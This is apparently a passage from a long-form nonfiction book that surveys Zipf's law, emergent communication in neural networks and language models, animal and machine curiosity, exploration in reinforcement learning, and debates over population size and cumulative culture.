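Kershenbaum suggests searching signals from space for statistical signs of language. One candidate is Zipf's law of abbreviation, the tendency of common words to be shorter than rare ones. It appears to hold in every human language, as Gilman, Durrant and colleagues (2025) note in *Does Zipf’s law of abbreviation shape birdsong?*. The usual explanation is that speakers save effort by shortening the words they say most.

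Whale communication has some of these features. In 2025 Inbal Arnon and colleagues reported that humpback song contains recurring chunks, a few very common and many rare, in a distribution much like that of human words. The same year, in *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas*, Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues found that sperm whales' groups of clicks differ in sound quality as well as rhythm, and argued that the two combine freely. This could give the whales many more distinct signals, but it doesn't show that the parts have meanings, since the sounds in "cat" also combine freely with others and mean nothing by themselves.

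Statistics like these can also arise without meaning. If a monkey hits three keys at random, "a", "b" and the space bar, the chance that the next word after a space is exactly "a" is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, while the chance that it is "ab" is 1/27. Short words are therefore more common, even though the monkey isn't saving effort or communicating anything.

Effort can also produce the pattern without communication. *Cultural Transmission Promotes the Emergence of Statistical Properties That Support Language Learning* reports an experiment in which people only had to reproduce sequences that earlier participants had produced. Shorter units soon became more frequent, with an average correlation of −0.31 between length and frequency, close to the correlation of about −0.3 in natural languages. Humpback song could have word-like statistics because whales learn it from each other and find some parts easier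 to sing, even if none of it refers to anything.

### Two networks with no reason to be brief

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a code can work very well without following Zipf's law. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) trained two neural networks, neither of which had seen any human language, to play a Lewis game with 1,000 meanings. The most common meaning came up 13% of the time, 1,000 times as often as the rarest. The speaker could use up to 30 symbols from an alphabet of 40, one of which ended the message. Two ordinary symbols would have been enough, since 39 × 39 is 1,521, but the average message was 29.4 symbols long, compared with 3.7 for English words. The most common meanings also got the longest messages, the reverse of Zipf's law. A large earlier survey had found no human or animal system that did this.

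The speaker used these long messages because the listener could tell them apart more easily. Even before training, the listener's internal responses differed more between long messages than between shorter ones. The speaker also faced no penalty for length. People behave similarly in experiments where longer names take no extra effort.

When Chaabouni and colleagues added 0.5 to the loss for every symbol, the average length fell to 7.2 and common meanings got shorter messages. This is because dropping a symbol from the most common message lowers the average loss by 0.13 × 0.5, or about 0.07, while dropping one from the rarest lowers it by only a thousandth as much. When the penalty was too large, the networks didn't learn to communicate at all.

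Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020), in *LazImpa*, found that replacing a symbol at random in the networks' long messages changed the listener's answer at only 11% of positions, nearly all of them at the end. They then trained a "lazy" speaker, which was penalized for long messages once the pair was communicating well, and an "impatient" listener, which had to guess the meaning after every symbol. The listener's early guesses rewarded the speaker for putting the information first. With both changes, the average message was 5.5 symbols long, about the same as the average for the 1,000 most common words in four human languages.

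Impatience alone gave common meanings shorter messages, though these still averaged around 20 symbols. Laziness alone failed because the useful symbols were at the end of the messages, so shortening the messages caused errors, and the errors switched off the length penalty. Rita and colleagues conclude that a code as efficient as human language needs both impatience and laziness. That may be right for efficiency, but Chaabouni and colleagues had already produced Zipf's law with a constant penalty and an ordinary listener.

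Most animals probably face both pressures, since calling takes energy and an animal that waits for the end of a long alarm call may get eaten. If an alien could communicate with almost no effort and its listeners were in no hurry, it might have no short words for common things. A search that relied on Zipf's law would then miss its messages.

### Networks with too much memory

Networks that invent their own codes also don't reliably make them compositional. Galke and Raviv attribute this partly to memory, since a large network can easily store 1,000 unrelated names, which makes structure less necessary. A 2022 reanalysis by Henry Conklin and Kenny Smith found that the measure of compositionality used in earlier work missed structure in codes that had several forms for the same meaning. This explained much of the earlier finding that many networks without obviously structured codes handled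 new combinations of features just as well, which had suggested that compositional codes gave networks no benefit.

The most reliable way to get compositional codes is to reset some of the networks' weights periodically, so that part of the system has to relearn the code. This creates Kirby's pressure for ease of learning without any parents or offspring. Galke and Raviv also report that people, small networks and the language model GPT-3 all generalise better after learning a more structured language. Networks therefore seem to benefit from structure as people do, but their conditions don't always favour a structured code.

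Group size is a similar case. Larger human communities tend to develop more systematic languages, probably because nobody can remember a separate way of talking to each of many partners, but larger groups of identical networks don't. The effect partly appeared when researchers gave the networks different learning rates. It also appeared when they tied each speaker to a listener, so that the same agent both produced and understood messages.

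### Codes invented by language models

Recent experiments use language models in place of networks with no prior training. *GLOSSOGEN* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of models a fictional emergency. One model could see a sick alien's symptoms, the other had the instructions for treating it, and each character they sent used up one second of the time available. The researchers ran 120 trials of 15 rounds each with models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

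The agents wrote ordinary English when they had 2,000 seconds. When they had only 150 seconds but could discuss their methods between rounds without a limit, they often invented codes. In one code, "T1 lf gnt 12s" meant a gentle tone near all six of the alien's faces for 12 seconds, starting from the left. Most rounds with the 150-second limit still failed, and nearly all failed without the discussions.

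The codes had some structure. Agents could sometimes write and understand combinations that had never come up before, and tighter limits produced more reusable parts. When a newcomer replaced one of the agents, it asked about terms it couldn't break down, such as "P4", more often than about terms it could, such as "12s". The learner's advantage shown in the table of invented words therefore also appeared in a fairly realistic task. Two weaker models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, kept to English and failed every time under the tight limit. They also succeeded only 31% of the time with 2,000 seconds, compared with 92% for the stronger models, so the task itself may have been too hard for them.

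*From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of memory in a simpler game, in which two copies of one model communicated about eight objects that differed in colour, shape and size. When both copies could read an automatic table of past successes, they reached 83% accuracy, but their codes had essentially no compositional structure. The learning argument predicts this, because a code doesn't need to be learnable if everyone can look it up. Pairs that could see only the last 20 rounds developed codes with somewhat more structure, but they reached 66% accuracy and often used one message for several objects. These differences are uncertain because there were only three runs of each kind.

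*Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya, 2026) used a much larger set of 4,096 objects, each a string of four letters, and two different models. The models' weights stayed fixed while a separate program rewrote their instructions based on their scores. Each agent could see only 19 past rounds, too few to memorise the names. In successful runs, the agents gave each letter its own block of three symbols, so that "zjvx" became "ggm mgm gmm mmm", and the code worked for objects they had never discussed. In another game, the messages were too short for separate blocks. Some pairs encoded the whole object as a number in base six, but only after the researchers penalised the sender for reusing messages and made other changes to help.

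All these agents had already learned English, and presumably a good deal about abbreviations, codes and number bases. Two engineers with an expensive telegraph line would probably have done something similar, so the experiments are weak evidence that language would arise from nothing. They are better evidence about which pressures change a code, because the same models kept writing English when length didn't matter.

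### What trained systems can do without

Zipf's law seems to depend mostly on effort and time. Language models follow it because they learned from people who had reasons to be brief. Training on human preferences may even push the models away from brevity, since Galke and Raviv note that the raters whose preferences shape chatbots tend to judge longer answers more helpful.

Compositionality depends on having more to say than learners can memorise or have already heard. A trained system with a large memory and a fixed list of meanings can do without it, and so could an alien under the same conditions. A species that builds spaceships probably couldn't, because its members would keep having to describe new things to one another. Messages built from reusable parts are therefore a fairly safe prediction for technological aliens, and for machines that invent things together. Neither the experiments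 with blank networks nor the animal evidence gives much reason to expect Merge, or the rest of human grammar, as well. Watumull and Chomsky could reply that grammar evolved for thought and that communication came later, so a network's messages can't test their prediction. The prediction would then need evidence from inside minds that have never learned a human language, and nobody has found such evidence yet.

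## Curiosity and the value of information

Kershenbaum argues for curiosity by reasoning back from the radio telescope to the ancestors of whoever built it. A more general argument, based on the value of information, applies to any creature that faces the same kind of choice more than once, whether or not its descendants ever build anything.

### Two places to feed

Suppose an animal can feed in one of two places. The first always provides 0.55 units of food. The second provides either 1 unit or nothing, and the animal doesn't know the probability of getting food there, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The second place provides 0.5 units on average, so an animal with only one choice left should take the 0.55.

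With two choices left, the sure place yields 1.10 in total. Suppose the animal tries the unknown place first. Half the time it finds food, which raises its estimate of the probability to 2/3, so it does better to stay. The other half of the time it finds nothing, the estimate falls to 1/3, and it does better to go to the sure place. The average total is

0.5 + ½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.55 ≈ 1.108

The gain is tiny but grows with the number of choices. The first try loses 0.05, but what the animal learns adds about 0.058 to each later choice. With ten choices left, an animal that tries the unknown place once and then settles wherever looks better gets 5.98 on average instead of 5.5. If each choice has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the unknown place is worth trying first unless the sure place provides more than about 0.70.

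Information has value here only because it can change what the animal does. If the sure place provided 0.7, one success would raise the estimate for the unknown place to only 0.667. An animal with two choices left that tried the unknown place first would then go to the sure place whatever it had found, so the first choice would be wasted.

People behave roughly as this reasoning predicts, exploring more when they know that more choices remain (Kidd and Hayden, 2015, *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity*). Bumblebees seem to explore early in life, when they have the most flights left to benefit from it. *Life-Long Radar Tracking of Bumblebees* reports that individual bees began with exploration flights, on which they probably found most or all of the sites they would use for the rest of their lives.

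Only 5 to 25% of honeybee foragers are scouts that look for new food every day, according to *Search Behavior of Individual Foragers Involves Neurotransmitter Systems Characteristic for Social Scouting*, and the rest mostly keep returning to sites they know. One scout's discovery can feed many other bees, because she dances to show them where to go. A species can therefore depend on exploration even if most of its members do little of it.

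### A taste in place of a calculation

The calculation is easy with two places and two choices, but it quickly becomes impossible with dozens of places and thousands of choices. A real animal also doesn't know how many choices it has left. Selection could instead give it a preference for unfamiliar things, which it follows without knowing why this is useful, just as it eats when hungry without working out how much energy it will need.

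The simplest version is a novelty bonus. An animal that adds 0.1 to its estimate for anything untried would value the unknown place at 0.6 and try it before the sure one. The bonus has to shrink as the place becomes familiar, or the animal would keep going back to a bad one. Engineers use the same kind of bonus in a standard method called UCB (upper confidence bound), which adds √(2 ln t / n) to an option's average payoff, where t is the number of choices so far and n is how often the system has tried that option. After 100 choices, an option tried 50 times gets a bonus of 0.43, and one tried 5 times gets 1.36.

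Kidd and Hayden describe an experiment in which people chose among pictures with different hidden payoffs. Some of the pictures were already familiar, but familiarity was unrelated to the payoffs. People still tended to choose the unfamiliar ones, and their brains' reward signals responded as if those pictures were worth more.

Gathering information efficiently doesn't require much of a brain. The roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 nerve cells, searches a small area for about 15 minutes and then sets off in a new direction. *Maximally informative foraging by Caenorhabditis elegans* (Calhoun, Chalasani and Sharpee, 2014) reproduces this pattern with a model in which each move is the one that yields the most information about where the food is. Worms also often reject a thin patch of bacteria at first and look for a better one, as *Accept–reject decision-making revealed via a quantitative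 and ethological study of C. elegans* reports. But a simple rule can produce this kind of search without calculating the information gained, as *Caenorhabditis elegans foraging patterns follow a simple rule of thumb* (Madirolas, Al-Asmar and colleagues, 2023) indicates. The worm's search is therefore weak evidence that it wants information in any richer sense.

### When learning pays

Exploring is useless to an animal that can't learn from what it finds, and learning pays only if the cues are informative and the best action doesn't stay fixed over the generations. A small model shows where the boundary lies between Dornhaus's cactus bees, born knowing their one flower, and her bumblebees, which have to learn theirs. Suppose that in each generation one of two kinds of flower has nectar, and that it is the same kind in a share f of generations. A bee born preferring that kind succeeds with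 probability f. A bee that learns from cues picks the right kind with probability a, but pays c for its mistakes and lost time. Learning is better when

a − c > f

If the cues are right 80% of the time and c is 0.1, learning does better whenever f is below 0.7. The cactus bee's f is close to 1, so learning would only slow it down. If the cues are right just 55% of the time, the learner gets 0.45, which is worse than choosing at random.

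This condition applies to each problem separately, so an animal can be expert at one and incurious about another. Dornhaus gives the example of the reed warbler, which can tell a cuckoo's egg from its own by very subtle differences but will feed a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like its own young. The likely explanation is that warblers reject so many of the cuckoo eggs that they rarely face a cuckoo chick. Feeding whatever is in the nest is then nearly always right, and selection hardly favours looking more closely.

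### Paying for useless information

An animal that samples an unknown feeding place may just be foraging well. To test for curiosity in the stricter sense, researchers offer information that the animal can't use. In one experiment that Kidd and Hayden describe, monkeys chose between two gambles, each with an even chance of a large or a small squirt of juice after 2.25 seconds. One gamble immediately showed a symbol revealing which squirt was coming. The monkeys reliably chose the gamble with the informative symbol, though the symbol could not change the juice or bring it sooner. In a later version they gave up juice for the information, and the researchers calculated that information about a reward was worth about 25% of the reward itself. The monkeys gave up more juice when the stakes were higher.

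*To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) reviews research that found the same preference in rats, pigeons and starlings. *Wouldn't you like to know?* (Thau, 2026) reports it in thirsty mice, which chose between two ports with equal chances of water. In 78% of choices, they picked the port whose smells signalled the outcome, and they still preferred it when it gave 4 to 6 microlitres less water. Starlings gave up much more, preferring an option that signalled the outcome and fed them on 5% of tries to one that gave no signal and fed them on 50%.

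One explanation is that the animals want good news more than knowledge. A symbol that has often come before juice becomes pleasant in itself, while the animal more or less ignores the symbol for bad news. Pigeons fit this account, because they don't seem to seek signals that could only indicate a bad outcome. Rats fit it less well, since they chose the informative option even when nothing obvious signaled the food. Monkeys and people want advance information more when the outcome is more uncertain, as expected if they are curious.

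Marco Vasconcelos and colleagues attributed the starlings' choice to conditions in the wild, where a bird can leave once it learns that no food is coming. Suppose that reaching a patch takes 1 second and that any food takes another 10 to appear. At patches that have food half the time but give no clue, every try takes 11 seconds, so the bird eats once every 22 seconds on average. At patches that have food only 20% of the time but signal at once whether it is coming, the bird waits only when it is. Its tries average 3 seconds, so it eats once every 15. In a laboratory that makes the bird wait regardless, it would eat only once every 55 seconds at the second kind of patch, but starlings still prefer that kind.

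Ajuwon and colleagues treat this as a reason to think the birds need not be curious. That seems only partly right. If selection gave the birds a taste for information instead of a way to calculate its value, they should seek information even when it has no use, as they do in the laboratory. It is still unclear how broad this taste is, since nearly all these experiments offer information about food.

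In *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques*, Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues (2026) let Japanese macaques touch one of two buttons to make a puppet pop up from behind a hedge on a screen, with no food or other reward. One button made the puppet appear in almost the same spot each time, while the other made its position moderately unpredictable. The monkeys chose the moderately unpredictable button 9.6 percentage points more often than in sessions where no puppet appeared. When the alternative was a puppet that appeared completely at random, the increase was 13.5 points. Only eight monkeys took part in the first comparison and only five in the second.

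The result fits what psychologists have found in people. Adults are most curious about trivia questions when they have some idea of the answer but aren't sure of it, and babies look away soonest from sequences that are either very predictable or very surprising. Both preferences would steer a learner towards things it is ready to learn.

### Fish, bees and flies

Evidence from outside mammals and birds is much scarcer. In *Do goldfish like to be informed?*, Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) gave eight goldfish the same kind of choice, with a 5-second wait and an even chance of food. Each fish made more than 500 choices over 30 days. The fish learned which signals meant food but never came to prefer the option that provided those signals.

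Goldfish learn by association much as birds do, so if good news were enough to produce the preference, they would probably have shown it. The experiment is therefore some evidence that curiosity explains the preference in the species that have it, and some evidence against curiosity being a trait of vertebrates in general. If fish really lack the preference, either birds and mammals evolved it separately or it evolved in their common ancestor after the split from fish. However, the evidence for these conclusions is weak because the experiment tested only eight goldfish in one task.

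The 2024 review found no data from invertebrates on this kind of choice and suggested testing cuttlefish. The nearest evidence comes from play. In *Do bumble bees play?* (Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues, 2022), bees repeatedly rolled small balls that offered no sugar. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* (Chittka, Skeels and colleagues, 2025) points out that bees give up on an empty flower after a few visits, whereas they kept returning to the balls and rolled them more over time. Young bees rolled them more than old ones, as expected if the activity teaches them something useful for later. Some fruit flies also seem to choose to ride a small carousel. Both behaviours look rewarding in themselves, but the reward might be exercise or sensation rather than information.

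### Reward for surprise

Engineers can install the taste directly. Reinforcement learning works badly when rewards are rare, as in a game where the first points come after hundreds of correct moves, because a beginner never earns anything to learn from. One solution is an intrinsic reward, which the system generates for itself. The system predicts what it will observe next, and its reward is the error:

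r = (observation − prediction)²

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewards of this general kind in the early 1990s. In 2017, Deepak Pathak and colleagues used one to train an agent that got through about 30% of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* without receiving any points from the game. The agent had to learn to survive in order to keep seeing new things.

An agent rewarded for its prediction errors can get stuck watching random noise. Suppose a lamp always lights when the agent pulls a lever, while a screen shows 0 or 1 at random. If the agent starts by predicting 0.5 for both, its squared error is 0.25 on each. Its error for the lamp soon falls to almost zero, but its error for the screen stays at 0.25 because 0.5 is already the best possible prediction, so the agent keeps watching the screen. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues put a noisy TV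 in a virtual maze and found that it greatly slowed the agents' progress towards the goal.

Pathak's agent could ignore leaves moving in the wind, because it predicted only the features of a scene that depended on its own actions. But Burda's agents had a remote control that changed the channel on a TV, so the images on the screen did depend on their actions.

A better fix is to reward learning progress, the amount by which the error falls. The lamp then yields a total reward of 0.25 and becomes boring, and the screen yields none from the start. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan built robots on this principle in the 2000s. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, measured progress by how much shorter a learner can make its description of what it has seen. A thousand alternating 0s and 1s take 1,000 bits to record until the learner notices the pattern, and a few dozen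 afterwards. The learner is rewarded once for that saving. A thousand random binary digits take 1,000 bits however long the learner studies them, so they are never interesting.

Learning progress is harder to measure than error, because a system has to detect small improvements amid noise. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes a new way of rewarding learning progress, partly because people seem to monitor their own, but it still describes reliable exploration in the presence of noise as an open problem. Animals may have had to evolve a solution to the same problem, since they live among many unpredictable things that are not worth watching, such as ripples on water.

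### Agents with no goal except knowledge

Theorists have asked what a perfectly curious agent would do, starting from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that maximises reward while considering every world a computer could simulate. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau replaced the reward with a single goal, exploring the world. An early version of the agent sought the observations it considered least probable. This works in a world without chance, where an observation can be surprising only if it rules something out. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that noise distracts the agent when the world involves chance.

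Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, changed the goal to information gain, which measures how far an observation shifts the agent's beliefs about which world it is in:

gain = Σ (new probability) × log₂(new probability / old probability)

The sum runs over all the worlds the agent considers possible. If it thinks the lever is equally likely to control the lamp or do nothing, one pull shows which is true, and the gain is 1 × log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. If it already knows that the screen is random, each new digit has a probability of one half in every world it considers possible, so the agent's beliefs don't change and the gain is zero however long it watches.

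This agent learns to predict the results even of actions it never takes. It also avoids traps it could never escape, presumably because a trapped agent has little left to learn. If so, caution about something like death can follow from curiosity alone, without any history of survival and reproduction. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that such agents don't have to balance exploring against using what they know, because exploring is their only goal.

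No computer could run the ideal agent, because it has to weigh infinitely many worlds. It is still proof that knowledge can be a final goal even in an agent that did not evolve. It does not show whether any ordinary training process would produce that goal.

### What a language model can explore

A model trained to predict a fixed text has nothing to explore, because engineers choose the passages and its predictions don't affect which one comes next. It is like an animal that sees every day what both feeding places provide and only has to guess in advance. The model therefore never has a reason to give up reward for information.

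Training a network to act for reward is different because it can favour exploration. Suppose engineers train a network on many pairs of feeding places, each with one sure place and a new unknown one, and reward it for the total from two choices. Trying the unknown place first earns an average of 1.108, against 1.10 for starting with the sure place, so training favours the unknown place. If the engineers reward each choice only for its own payoff, training favours the sure place. In 2016 Yan Duan and colleagues trained a network in much this way on bandit problems, which are choices among options with unknown payoffs. The trained network could explore new problems without further changes to its weights. It had no ancestors, no human text and no novelty bonus, so useful exploration seems to require only repeated choices and a reward that covers all of them.

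Early language models explored poorly. In 2024 Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 simple bandit problems. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when it was given a summary of the results so far and reasoned step by step. In 2025 Thomas Schmied and colleagues found that Google's Gemma 2 models could often explain the right strategy without following it. The largest model reasoned correctly 87% of the time, but in 58% of those cases it chose the option with the best rewards so far. Training on rewards reduced the problem.

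*CoEx* (2025) traces part of this bias to the examples that agents learn from. An example of a successful task shows the steps that worked but leaves out the failed attempts that led to them. Much human writing probably leaves out the same thing, since people tend to publish what they found rather than how they searched for it.

Reward training can make a language model better at bandit problems without making it explore more. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) compared models trained by reward with models trained to imitate expert play. The two did equally well on familiar kinds of problem, and the reward-trained models did better on unfamiliar ones. But both kinds of training made models greedier and more likely to stop exploring too soon. This does little harm on most problems, so it doesn't show in the average score. Language models also bring expectations from language to the task, which a blank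 network would not have. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that these expectations bias the balance between trying options and sticking with them.

Training can also use up the variety it depends on. A model that learns by having its mathematics answers checked explores only through chance differences among the answers it samples. Ganqu Cui and colleagues reported in 2025 that this variety shrinks quickly during training and that scores level off as it runs out. Runpeng Dai and colleagues responded the same year with a version of the novelty bonus that rewards a model for answers to which it assigned a low probability. Scores on competition mathematics rose by about three points.

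### Asking the right question

A language model's most natural way to explore is to ask questions. A yes-or-no question yields 1 bit of information if both answers are equally likely, but an average of only 0.47 bits if one of them is 90% likely. In 2025 Gabriel Grand and colleagues used this measure in a version of the game Battleship in which players could ask about the hidden ships before firing. Llama 4 Scout, a fairly weak model, beat people in 8% of games by itself. It beat them in 82% when combined with a program that generated many possible boards and used them to choose informative questions and good shots. The model could phrase useful questions, and the program made up for its failure to work out which ones to ask.

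Belinda Li and colleagues isolated that failure in QuestBench, another test from 2025. Each problem lacked exactly one necessary fact, and the model had to pick the question that would supply it. Leading models did well on school mathematics but picked the right question only 40 to 50% of the time on logic and planning, including on problems they could solve once they had the fact.

The length of the horizon matters here, as in the feeding example. A question makes the current reply less helpful and later ones more helpful, so a model whose reward depends on each reply separately will learn to guess rather than ask. In CollabLLM, also from 2025, Shirley Wu and colleagues instead rewarded each reply for its estimated effect on the rest of the conversation. The model asked more questions and did better at tasks such as writing documents with a user.

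Each of these models explores or asks questions because doing so raised its reward, and further training would remove the habit if it no longer did. None of them needs to care about knowing anything to behave this way. A model's descriptions of itself are poor evidence that it does care, because its training text contains many expressions of curiosity and developers may also train it to sound curious. Anthropic announced in 2024 that it trains its Claude models to show traits such as curiosity.

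A lasting taste for knowledge would also be of little use to most models. If a model's weights are fixed and it keeps no notes, it loses what it learns when the conversation ends, whereas an animal can use what it learned when young for the rest of its life. Systems that keep memories from one task to the next have a longer horizon, so training them on their results over many tasks might favour a taste more like the animals'. Researchers could then give these systems the same choice as the monkeys, between keeping the full reward and giving up a little of it to learn a fact that can't affect the outcome. A system that explores only when doing so increases its reward would decline to learn the fact.

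## Cumulative culture, and what language models inherit from it

Most of what a curious animal learns disappears when it dies, unless others have copied it. In cumulative culture, knowledge passes from one generation to the next and improves along the way, until it exceeds what any individual could have invented. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the smartphone as an example. A species could have intelligence and language, the steps that lead to technology in Kershenbaum's chain, and still never build a radio telescope if each generation had to rediscover nearly everything. An alien that lived for 100,000 years and forgot nothing might build one without a culture, though it would still have to accumulate knowledge. Creatures with short lives seem to need faithful copying, some way of improving on the copy, and perhaps a large number of learners to develop technology.

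### How many learners a skill needs

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modelled a group of N people who each try to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation, such as the best maker of fishing nets. Most of them do worse than the person they copy, typically by an amount α. But their results vary, with a spread of β, and a few people end up better than the original through luck or experiment. The group's average skill, z̄, then changes each generation by

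Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The logarithm appears because the best person in a large group is usually further above average than the best person in a small one. In this model the lead is β ln N on average. The 0.577 comes from Henrich's assumption that lucky results stray further than unlucky ones, which puts the average copy slightly above the most common one. He derived the formula from the Price equation, with pupils in place of offspring. The equation's covariance term is the gain from choosing whom to copy, and its other term is the average error in copying.

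Skill improves only if the number of learners, N, is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577), where α is the copying loss and β is the spread. The threshold is about 83 learners if the copying loss is 5 times the spread, and about 616 if it is 7 times the spread. A group of 200 would therefore get better at the easier skill and worse at the harder one, without anyone becoming less intelligent.

Henrich used the model to explain the simple technology of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. He estimated that about 800 people, out of a population of 4,000, would have been learning any given skill. His formula implies that 800 learners can maintain a skill only if its loss-to-spread ratio is below about 7.3. Bone tools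 became rarer and vanished about 3,500 years ago, while stone tools improved slightly, which the model allows for skills that are easy to copy. Climate seems a poor explanation for the losses, because the people of Tierra del Fuego lived ten degrees further south, in similar cold winds, and made bone-tipped arrows in fourteen steps with seven different tools. Unlike the Tasmanians, they kept in touch with larger groups on the mainland.

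### Doubts about population size

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) reject both the model and this history. The link between numbers and skill disappears if people copy their parents or do whatever most others do, and studies of small societies suggest that children learn mainly from their parents. Henrich had partly anticipated this objection. He calculated that if people copy their parents some of the time, skills change more slowly but the threshold stays the same. But his formula gives no change when everyone copies their parents, so it holds only if parents pass on their skills without loss. If copying a parent instead loses as much as copying the best performer, half of all learners copy their parents, and the spread stays the same, then the skill that needed 83 learners would need about 7,000.

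The Tasmanian evidence is also weaker than it looks. According to Vaesen and colleagues, bone points are the only artefact that Tasmanians definitely stopped making, and making one takes little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make. Of eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause of complex technology, six found no effect of population size, and five of those six pointed to environmental risk.

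Some of the evidence supports Henrich. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that, among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits. Mark Collard worked on both this study and the critique. The disagreement may come partly from different definitions of "complex". *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) found that population size matters much less if a complex tool is defined as one whose parts depend on each other, rather than simply as one that is hard to copy.

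Population size is therefore a doubtful explanation of what happened in Tasmania. It still seems safe to say that copying loses knowledge and that something has to make up for the loss. A large population can do this, but writing reduces the loss, and a computer can copy a file with no loss at all. The need for hundreds of learners comes from poor copying, so it wouldn't apply to every alien or machine.

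### Skills that animals could not invent

Two experiments published in March 2024 suggest that other animals can learn from others what they could not work out for themselves, an ability many researchers believed only humans had.

Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024, *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*) built a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way before it could push a red one to reach sugar water. Pushing the blue tab earned no reward by itself. Three colonies had access to these boxes for 12 or 24 days, and no bee opened one. The researchers could train bees to do it only by temporarily putting sugar under the blue tab as well. They then let 15 untrained bees forage alongside trained ones, and five learned to open the box without ever getting a reward for the first step.

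Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, gave two groups, 66 chimpanzees in all, a kind of vending machine. To get food, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open, put the ball in and push the drawer shut. None managed this in three months, although each group once broke the lid off and took the food. The researchers then trained one female in each group, and 14 other chimpanzees learned the skill, each after seeing at least nine successes. Watching was often not enough, and one chimpanzee, Maggie, never learned despite seeing 289 successes.

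These results are good evidence that animals can learn skills they could not invent on their own, at least within weeks or months. A chimpanzee lives for decades and might have solved the machine eventually. But people designed the tasks and taught the first bees and chimpanzees, so the experiments tested copying and did not test improvement.

Homing pigeons seem to improve on the knowledge they inherit from earlier generations. In an experiment that Bridges and colleagues describe, pairs of pigeons found efficient routes home faster when researchers kept replacing one of the birds with a newcomer than when the pair stayed together. However, a single pigeon could in principle have found the final route.

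### Culture that keeps going

Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, accept that other animals also accumulate culture and copy it faithfully. They argue that human culture is distinctive because it can keep producing new kinds of thing, whereas animal cultures develop for a while and then stop. Morgan gives the example of leafcutter ants in ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024). A young queen takes a mouthful of her mother's fungus with her to start a new colony, and over millions of years the ants' crop has become genetically different from wild fungus. This long accumulation hasn't given the ants a general ability to invent things.

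Morgan suspects that animals have trouble imagining long sequences or subgoals. To make his children's breakfast, he has to get out the pots, measure the ingredients, cook them and serve the result, and each step has smaller steps within it. Someone who can put goals inside other goals has no fixed limit on the procedures they can learn, much as recursion removes the limit on the length of a sentence. The bumblebees' reluctance to push a tab that gave them no reward fits this idea, though that evidence comes from only one species and one puzzle box.

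This seems a better account of what technology requires than accumulation alone, since a spaceship needs many inventions that were useless until others existed. But it doesn't explain why human culture became open-ended. *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution* (2025) offers one reason to expect open-endedness to be uncommon. In its simulations, open-ended growth was extremely rare and depended on historical accidents. It occurred only when technologies and the range of possibilities open to inventors changed together. Random disturbances had to keep the system from settling down, while selection kept the technologies effective enough to sustain further growth.

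### Humanity's late start

Powell draws a similar conclusion from prehistory. She told Carroll that humans had language, imitation, mind-reading and close cooperation for hundreds of thousands of years, and possibly more than a million, before their culture accumulated much. For about 99% of their history they had roughly the ecological impact of other social carnivores. There may have been only about 20,000 people in the world for tens of thousands of years, and they could easily have died out.

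If the abilities existed for so long with so little result, having them doesn't make cumulative culture likely. Powell thinks cumulative culture needed many separate adaptations that happened to come together. For example, our ancestors' hands became free because walking upright was an efficient way to move, millions of years before anyone used them much for fine work. She doubts that humans are any smarter than dolphins, and attributes the difference in what they have achieved to cumulative culture. This is also the closest she comes to a biological explanation of why nobody has detected an alien civilisation.

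A step that took a long time to happen isn't necessarily improbable, as Mills and colleagues argued about the late appearance of humans. If Henrich is right, cumulative culture may have been delayed because it needed enough people in contact with each other, and it would have taken off wherever populations grew. But Vaesen and colleagues cite genetic estimates that don't fit this explanation well, in which Europe's richer Stone Age toolkits appeared when its population was at a historic low.

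A late improvement in the brain doesn't explain the evidence well either. *The Acheulean handaxe* points out that signs of modern behaviour appeared at several African sites 90,000 to 70,000 years ago, then disappeared and later returned, which is hard to explain by a lasting genetic change. The failure of both explanations supports Powell's argument, because it leaves no single cause that would be likely to operate on other planets.

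But it's uncertain how long humans had the necessary abilities. *The acheulean handaxe* questions whether handaxe-making was ever fully cultural, because the pace of change in stone tools rose sharply after handaxes disappeared, 300,000 to 200,000 years ago. If early toolmakers relied partly on instinct, they may have lacked some of the abilities Powell credits them with, in which case the wait was shorter than she thinks. Her conclusion is still plausible, but cumulative culture on the human scale has appeared only once, so she can't get around observer selection by pointing to repeated evolution, as she did for minds.

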